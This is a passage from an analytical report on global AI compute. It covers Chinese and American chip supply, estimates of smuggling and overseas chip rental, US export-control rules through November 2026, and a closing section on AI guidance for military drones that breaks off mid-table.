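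The chokepoint also affects only new chips. Chips already delivered will work for years, and their buyers can use them without any supplier's approval.

China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, and it has tightened controls on mineral exports in past disputes. But it would suffer more than the United States from a general breakdown in the chip trade. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traced chips through national accounts of what each industry buys from the others, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

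### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch's estimates are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

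The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also arrived at about 4% for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips. Its figure for 2027 is 2%, even if Huawei doubles its output to 4 million, because Nvidia's production is growing faster.

Memory is the more urgent of Huawei's two problems. About half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. Roughly another third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

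The other problem is transistor density. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, which takes more power and factory capacity.

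For generating text, the gap is narrower than the 4% figure suggests, because a chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Epoch guesses that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. A buyer who only wants to run a finished model might therefore do reasonably well with Huawei's chip, if the software works and the chip is available to buy.

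Outside China, governments that can't buy AI chips from Nvidia mostly have no alternative. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad, so for now these governments can't count on Huawei as a replacement.

Chinese data centres are correspondingly smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Neither Huawei nor the government publishes the site's computing capacity, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, then estimated how much heat those units could remove and, from that, how much electricity the computers inside could use. Coloured smears over the cooling fans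 in the images showed that the fans were turning. They excluded the northern part of the campus, which had too little cooling for AI chips.

Huawei's sales figures then suggested which chips were available to fill the buildings. The resulting estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That gives Horinger roughly 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or an eighth at the top of the interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of construction at the site, projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

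Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, seven per cent of the total at the world's largest data centre. That is still about as much as the largest had a little over two years ago. In August 2024 it was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At the speed of an H100 in ordinary use, 81,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about six months. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because its software is less mature.

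DeepSeek reportedly plans a similar data centre for its own use. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a site with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Each chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so the site would have the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger. It would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Although China is short of chips, people in countries with no large data centres could still download the models DeepSeek trains there.

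### Where the chips have gone

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate national shares indirectly. Epoch AI has done this in two ways.

| Method | Period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up known computing clusters | In place in May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Following chips through customs records | Acquired since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

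For the May 2025 estimate, Epoch AI compared the combined performance of large AI computing sites in each country, using a list compiled from public information. Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares, even though they have long had powerful scientific supercomputers.

The October 2026 estimate uses trade data instead. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so researchers can trace them from there. Epoch then adds the chips that China makes for itself. China's share is about 18% of chips but only about 10% of compute, because it relies more on weaker chips.

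The two estimates probably differ for several reasons. A list of known sites overrepresents countries whose companies advertise their data centres, as American companies tend to, and misses many smaller sites elsewhere. That would explain why everyone else's share is so much larger in the customs data. Timing probably explains part of the difference for China. AI chip sellers deliver more compute every year, so a total that runs into 2026 is weighted heavily towards recent purchases. These have gone increasingly to the United States, which accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

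Both estimates may be too low for China. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Customs records omit smuggled chips.

Site-by-site research has improved since 2025 but is still far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. For the rest, specialists can identify at most the country where it is located.

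### Location, ownership and law

Knowing which country a chip is in isn't enough to tell who controls it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where companies have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies have nine recorded positions, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies have one position, while work in Vietnam accounts for four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor its local operations are enough to show that a country's government has control.

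Epoch AI estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is almost the same as the American share in the customs data, but only by coincidence, because the five companies have data centres in many countries and the United States also contains chips that belong to others. The ownership data are cruder for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all Chinese customers into one group, so its data don't separate internet companies from military institutes.

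The owner of a chip is often not its user. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Smaller customers rent from the same companies, and they don't need to be near a data centre to do so. The owner can respond to misuse by closing a renter's account, which Nvidia can't do once it has sold the chip.

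Sales figures can be even more misleading about location. Nvidia recorded $104 billion of its 2025 revenue through its Singapore subsidiary, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), a digest of a *Financial Times* story. The chips may have been elsewhere, because a company can send the invoice to one country, assemble the servers in another and install them in a third.

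American law can affect chip supplies well beyond the United States. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new rules on Chinese access to AI compute, including through cloud companies. Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. The rules also concerned chips made with processes about a decade old, and the Taiwanese company TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result, according to seldon.report's *Treasury Department still waiting for answers from Nvidia* (2026).

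A country can send police into a data centre on its territory, order the owner through its courts to hand over records, and cut off the electricity. A single chip in Malaysia might therefore come under Malaysian law because of where it is, American law because of how it was made, and a third country's law because of who is renting it.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Governments without AI chips on their territory lack the powers of governments that host them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) tried to identify these governments. They took a census of cloud regions and checked which AI chips the largest providers offered in each. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company offers to customers as a single location. They then sorted countries into three groups.

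- Compute North: countries that host chips powerful enough to be useful for developing AI models.
- Compute South: countries whose chips are better suited to running models that somebody else has trained.
- Compute Desert: countries with no AI chips in the public cloud.

They argued that countries in the first group are better placed to regulate how companies develop AI, while those in the second can at most influence how companies deploy it. Countries in the third group have to rely on computers abroad.

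The census recorded which kinds of chip were available in a place but not how many, so a country with one small cloud region of modern chips could be counted in the Compute North alongside the United States. It also covered only the public cloud, which excludes machines that companies, universities and armies keep for themselves. The line between North and South matters less for repurposing than for regulation, because a chip that can run a model can often fine-tune a small one too.

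The map has changed a good deal since 2024, or at least the plans have. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters includes these proposed sites in the Gulf and India:

| Site | Planned power | Rough compute, in H100-equivalents | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | 20 million | 2030 |
| DataVolt, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 gigawatts | 5 million | 2031 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 0.5 gigawatts | 1.5 million | 2030 |
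| Reliance, India | 1 gigawatt | 1.1 million | 2027 |

Epoch AI derived most of these figures from the planned electricity supply and the likely efficiency of future chips, and calls several of them very rough. Developers often build less than they announce, or build later than planned. The Gulf has also become a riskier place to build. In April 2026 Epoch judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of computing but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

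If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches its full size, the United Arab Emirates will host more compute than the five largest American companies owned at the end of 2025. But G42, the Emirati company that is to build the campus, will run it with several American companies, and the chips will need American export licences. Reliance is an Indian company building in India, so the Indian government has more control over the site, but its plan also depends on Nvidia's chips.

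South-East Asia expanded faster, but its position now looks less secure. Malaysia and its neighbours attracted data centres partly because Chinese AI developers wanted to use them. The November rules threaten that business and the case for building more data centres. Countries in the Compute Desert have gained less from the expansion. The largest planned sites on Epoch's list outside the United States were in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India.

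### How much is left for everyone else

The customs estimate leaves about 18% of the world's AI compute outside both the United States and China. To turn that into a quantity of hardware, one needs a world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, puts it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and 20 million is a reasonable round number for the end of 2025. It also fits Epoch's estimates for China, which imply a total of about 2 million there, or 10% of 20 million. The remainder is then

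0.18 × 20 million = 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

The share includes chips acquired in 2026, while the total is from around the beginning of that year. The share is also uncertain, and using the 10% from the cluster estimate would make the remainder 2 million.

Both figures are already too low for December 2026. Nvidia alone is making 23 million H100-equivalents this year, more than the entire stock when the year began. If the United States takes 78% of them and China 10%, the other countries get 12%, or about 2.8 million. That would bring their holdings to more than 6 million, even though their share of the total is shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

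The remaining 3.6 million H100-equivalents are scattered among dozens of countries and many companies, most of which have other work for them, so nobody can use them all together. If somebody could, they could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about four days. Fine-tuning takes far fewer chips. An ordinary data centre with 3,600 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of the remainder, has several hundred times the computing power needed to adapt a mid-sized open-weight model.

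These totals also leave out a lot of usable hardware. Epoch's ownership data begin in 2022 and cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so they miss chips from smaller manufacturers and any sold earlier. Older chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work, but many still work. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which dates from 2017. The totals also include some chips that are not in use, because they have broken down or are in storage until a data centre opens.

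Gaming chips are the biggest omission for small-scale misuse. People buy tens of millions of them a year, in almost every country. They are poor for training frontier models because they have little memory and large groups of them can't exchange data quickly enough. But a small group that wants to run or lightly adapt an existing model doesn't need chips that can train a frontier model, and it may already own a gaming chip.

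## How much computing power escapes export controls?

Chinese companies get the American chips they aren't allowed to buy mainly through smugglers, who bring them into China, and through data centres in other countries, which rent them out over the internet. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a wide margin of error. Estimates for rented chips range from about the same number to 9 million. Smuggling breaks American law, while renting was mostly lawful until 19 November 2026.

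The two routes matter for training large models and for running many copies of them, much more than for adapting a small one.

### American chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Until then, Chinese companies could buy the A100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. The new rule restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips that China could buy, the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly.

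In October 2023, BIS extended its export restrictions to more chips. It described the aim of this rule and its earlier one as limiting China's ability to buy, and to make, advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but very fast memory.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates Nvidia's lawful sales to China under each set of export rules.

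| Period | Nvidia's main chips for China | Number sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

China's lawful purchases grew even as the permitted chips got worse, because demand for AI was growing and buyers could make up for weaker chips by ordering more. The last row also understates what China got, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, and the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at generating text.

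In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave each country in a large middle group a quota of chips for 2025 to 2027. BIS set the quota in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The quota was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), a country could get up to twice as much by aligning its own controls with American ones, and could go beyond the quota by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted.

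The quotas never took effect. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. The repeal also removed an export category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That category had never covered open-weight models.

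US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. China's government then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not resume. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% share, and in January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, remained banned.

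King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, reports that H200 licences are said to be capped at 75,000 chips per customer. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so nine customers who bought their full allowance would get slightly more compute than Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because nobody had confirmed the orders, which seemed stuck between the US and Chinese governments.

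### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the chips that left lawful supply chains and once from the chips on sale in China. Both estimates should include every smuggled chip, so they ought to be similar.

The first estimate starts from a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. The list omits attempts known to have failed.

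| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro case | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| All other cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the total. Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, the list can't include smuggling that nobody has discovered. Epoch corrects for both problems:

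smuggled compute ≈ alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A rough estimate of the total depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators and journalists have found. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of Megaspeed's and all the rest, the reported cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also subtracts about a fifth for inaccurate reports, which leaves 153,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000.

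A detection rate of a quarter is close to Epoch's central assumption, which it based partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. But it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). The rough calculation gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch's full version, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone produces a range nearly that wide.

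The second estimate is possible because China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that America has restricted, so the sellers advertise. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another a single order of 2,000. The formula here is

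chips a year ≈ number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggling that goes through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The model uses skewed distributions, so the middle of those ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. The range for chips per seller is very wide, with an upper end almost 60 times the lower. For 2025, Epoch allowed for bigger sellers while the H20 was restricted, because the *Financial Times* had reported that one seller moved almost $400 million of chips in that period. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

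Epoch then averaged the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on the first, and got a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is nearer to the second estimate because both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging raises it. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be reasonable if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated. But several cases appear in both lists, and much of the evidence for each comes from journalists, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

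The alleged diversions come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the compute that China bought lawfully or made itself. That lawful and domestic supply must therefore be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the 660,000 that Epoch estimates were smuggled brings the total to about 1.9 million, of which smuggled chips make up roughly a third. Their share would be about a fifth at the bottom of Epoch's interval and more than half at the top.

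### Supermicro, Megaspeed and Nvidia's response

The stronger of the two cases that dominate the list comes from the US Justice Department, which has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment mentions only $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the defendants arranged were diverted there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of them arrived. These charges are unproven, and no court has yet ruled on most of the cases in the list.

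The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is that chips seem to be missing from its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while an inspection by Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, but the gap alone isn't evidence of where they went, so Epoch's estimate of the number that reached China goes as low as zero.

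*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), given to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, says that Nvidia's chief executive had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate and cooperate with government inquiries. Huang also believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. These statements are about what Huang and Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if a great many chips reached China.

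Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Scott warned of a possible cover-up, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the affair a huge national security scandal.

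In his written statement, Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling by itself. He listed Nvidia's measures against it, including software to help detect smuggled chips, a new chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that some senators still raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's board. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

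### Why other estimates differ

Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the amount smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI later took much of its resale model from their work. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and added its own simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch's comparison of the three estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval, in H100-equivalents |
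|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

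Over both years, Epoch's count of smuggled chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of compute is 47% higher. The gap in compute is larger because of assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Epoch had some evidence for this assumption, since the *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the black market and the Supermicro indictment also mentions it.

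Disagreements about the mix of chips are small compared with the width of each estimate's interval, which mostly reflects how little is known about undetected smuggling. A single discovery can also shift an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. The three estimates are similar in size but not independent, because they share sources and parts of their method. A mistake in the CNAS assumptions would therefore affect all of them.

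Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of the firm's work published on 5 December. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million of them. The number of H100 equivalents is higher if many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more work per watt. This estimate is well above Epoch's median, but it is nearly a year more recent, and smuggling in 2026 could explain much of the difference.

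### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without bringing it to China. It sends its data and instructions to a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, whose owner has bought the chips lawfully, and gets the results back over the internet. American export law was written for goods that cross borders, so a Chinese customer's use of chips that stayed abroad was generally not an export. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese financial site's copy of an article in the magazine *Caijing*, explained in August 2026 that such rentals were mostly lawful. Among the exceptions, companies on an American sanctions list needed permission, and nobody could lawfully deceive a cloud company about who the customer was.

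Large Chinese companies have therefore rented computing power openly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Much of the computing capacity under construction in the region will serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years.

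Estimates of the total vary even more than those for smuggling. King's estimate runs from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies had reported. The high figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and removing what the leading American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million. Sorting the smaller buyers further reduces that to 9 million that anyone could rent. China could be using all of it only if nobody else in the world were renting any.

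King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. It could easily be higher, because cloud companies have little reason to announce Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none gave a figure. ChinaTalk used a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals and reached a median estimate of 1.03 million, with a 90% interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

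On those figures, rental was China's largest single source of compute.

| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's median, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought lawfully from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, of how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He arrived at the same figure, about 2.8 million, without having seen the first result. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino says his estimate involved a lot of guesswork and notes that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

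Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a training run needs fast connections between the chips in a data centre, and the company training the model can be far away. *Caijing*'s sources in the data-centre business said that Chinese companies train abroad, where the chips are better, and run the finished models at home.

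The most contested example is Kimi K3, a large model that Moonshot released in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had trained it on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand to get round American controls. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress in AI came from self-reliance and cooperation, and objected to politicising technology. Two weeks later, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS had begun to map how Chinese companies were lawfully renting Nvidia chips overseas.

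### The rule of November 2026

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of chips the way it controls their shipment. The bill was still before the Senate in August. In November BIS went ahead with a rule based on its existing power over the chips themselves.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the shipper knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. The rule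 exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS threatens further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

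"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster, counted across all the data centres that work together as one. At 15,800 units per chip, that is about 760 H100s. At the speeds used earlier for fine-tuning, that many chips would need more than 50 years to repeat the training of Grok 4, but only about a minute to do the arithmetic for fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model. The BIS limit therefore affects the training of frontier models but has almost no bearing on adapting small ones.

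The rule may still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

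AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may reverse their earlier practice and train at home while running their models abroad. Nvidia had been tightening its own terms before the rule appeared, requiring overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of use non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

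An October forecast put China's rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of a *South China Morning Post* story. If BIS refuses most licences under the rule, rented compute should fall well short of that. But the rule provides only for case-by-case review, so the outcome depends largely on decisions officials have yet to make.

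### How much the controls still hold back

Enough computing power escapes export controls to train a frontier model. Epoch AI compares its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the total that xAI had at the end of 2025. Together, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks. But smugglers have delivered them in batches to many buyers, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia won't service them, so it is unclear how many anyone could use in a single large cluster. Rented chips are easier to use together, and their owners maintain them.

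China nevertheless has far less compute than the United States. Chinese companies had the use of an estimated 2.9 million H100-equivalents: 1.2 million bought lawfully or made in China, 660,000 smuggled and 1.03 million rented. The United States had about 14.4 million at the end of 2025, about five times as many. With the highest plausible values for both smuggling and rental, the Chinese total rises to 4.6 million, still less than a third of the American figure.

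Not all of that gap is due to the controls. American companies have spent more on data centres, and China's own government has restricted purchases of the H20. But prices suggest that Chinese buyers want many more chips than they can get. Smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and Downing reported in November that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million. Buyers would not pay such a premium if the controls were easy to get round.

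For repurposing, the number of chips in China may matter less than what Chinese developers do with them. With perhaps a fifth of America's compute, they have produced open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones. If Kratsios is right about Kimi K3, Moonshot trained one of these models on chips that it could not have bought for use in China. Someone who downloads that model can adapt it without a large cluster or chips from Thailand. The controls do more to limit how many copies of a model China can run at once. This affects a state that wants to operate thousands of AI agents much more than a criminal who needs a few.

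## Where do the drones and parts for AI-guided weapons come from?

Most of the drones and parts come from China, whose companies supply about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones (the kind with several propellers) and their parts. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, takes that figure from a 2024 policy brief, so it is a rough guide. The AI in a guided drone needs only a small, cheap processor, and supplies of those are much harder to control than supplies of data-centre chips.

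### What AI adds to a drone

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. The pilot depends on a radio link, which hills can block and an enemy can jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how AI can take over some of the pilot's work.

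The drone's computer can navigate without a satellite signal by comparing the camera's view with stored maps and satellite images. It recognises targets using a model trained on many labelled pictures of objects such as tanks and trucks. It follows a target by finding the same object in each new video frame and steering towards it. A pilot normally chooses the target and then hands over control for the final approach, so that the attack can continue if the pilot's link to the drone fails.

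According to Bondar, no drone in Ukraine in early 2025 found, chose and attacked a target entirely on its own. Bondar also discusses the subject in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

This software is better run on the drone than in a data centre, because the video and instructions would otherwise have to travel over the link that the enemy is jamming. Even a working link can add a delay of two or three seconds, which is a long time when the target is moving. The computation is also small enough to do on board. A small recognition model takes roughly 10 billion operations per image, so processing 30 images a second takes about 3 × 10^11 operations per second, less than a thousandth of what an H100 does in practice. One Ukrainian company told Bondar that its guidance module, including the camera, cost between $50 and $100.

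Much of the software is free, since Ukrainian developers build on open-source programs for recognising objects. Good training images are harder to get, because armies change their camouflage and decoys and developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage. Ukraine's defence ministry has a large collection of labelled images and lets vetted companies train on parts of it without taking the data away. Countries at peace and small armed groups have nothing similar.

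### How much does AI guidance improve the hit rate?

According to Bondar, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Bondar reports no trial or count of strikes behind these figures, only that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. The figures may be too high, because some of the companies in the study sell guidance systems and officers may have given drones with autonomous navigation the easier missions.

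The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. The table assumes a success rate of 75% with AI.

| Comparison without AI | Success rate | Improvement with AI |
|---|---|---|
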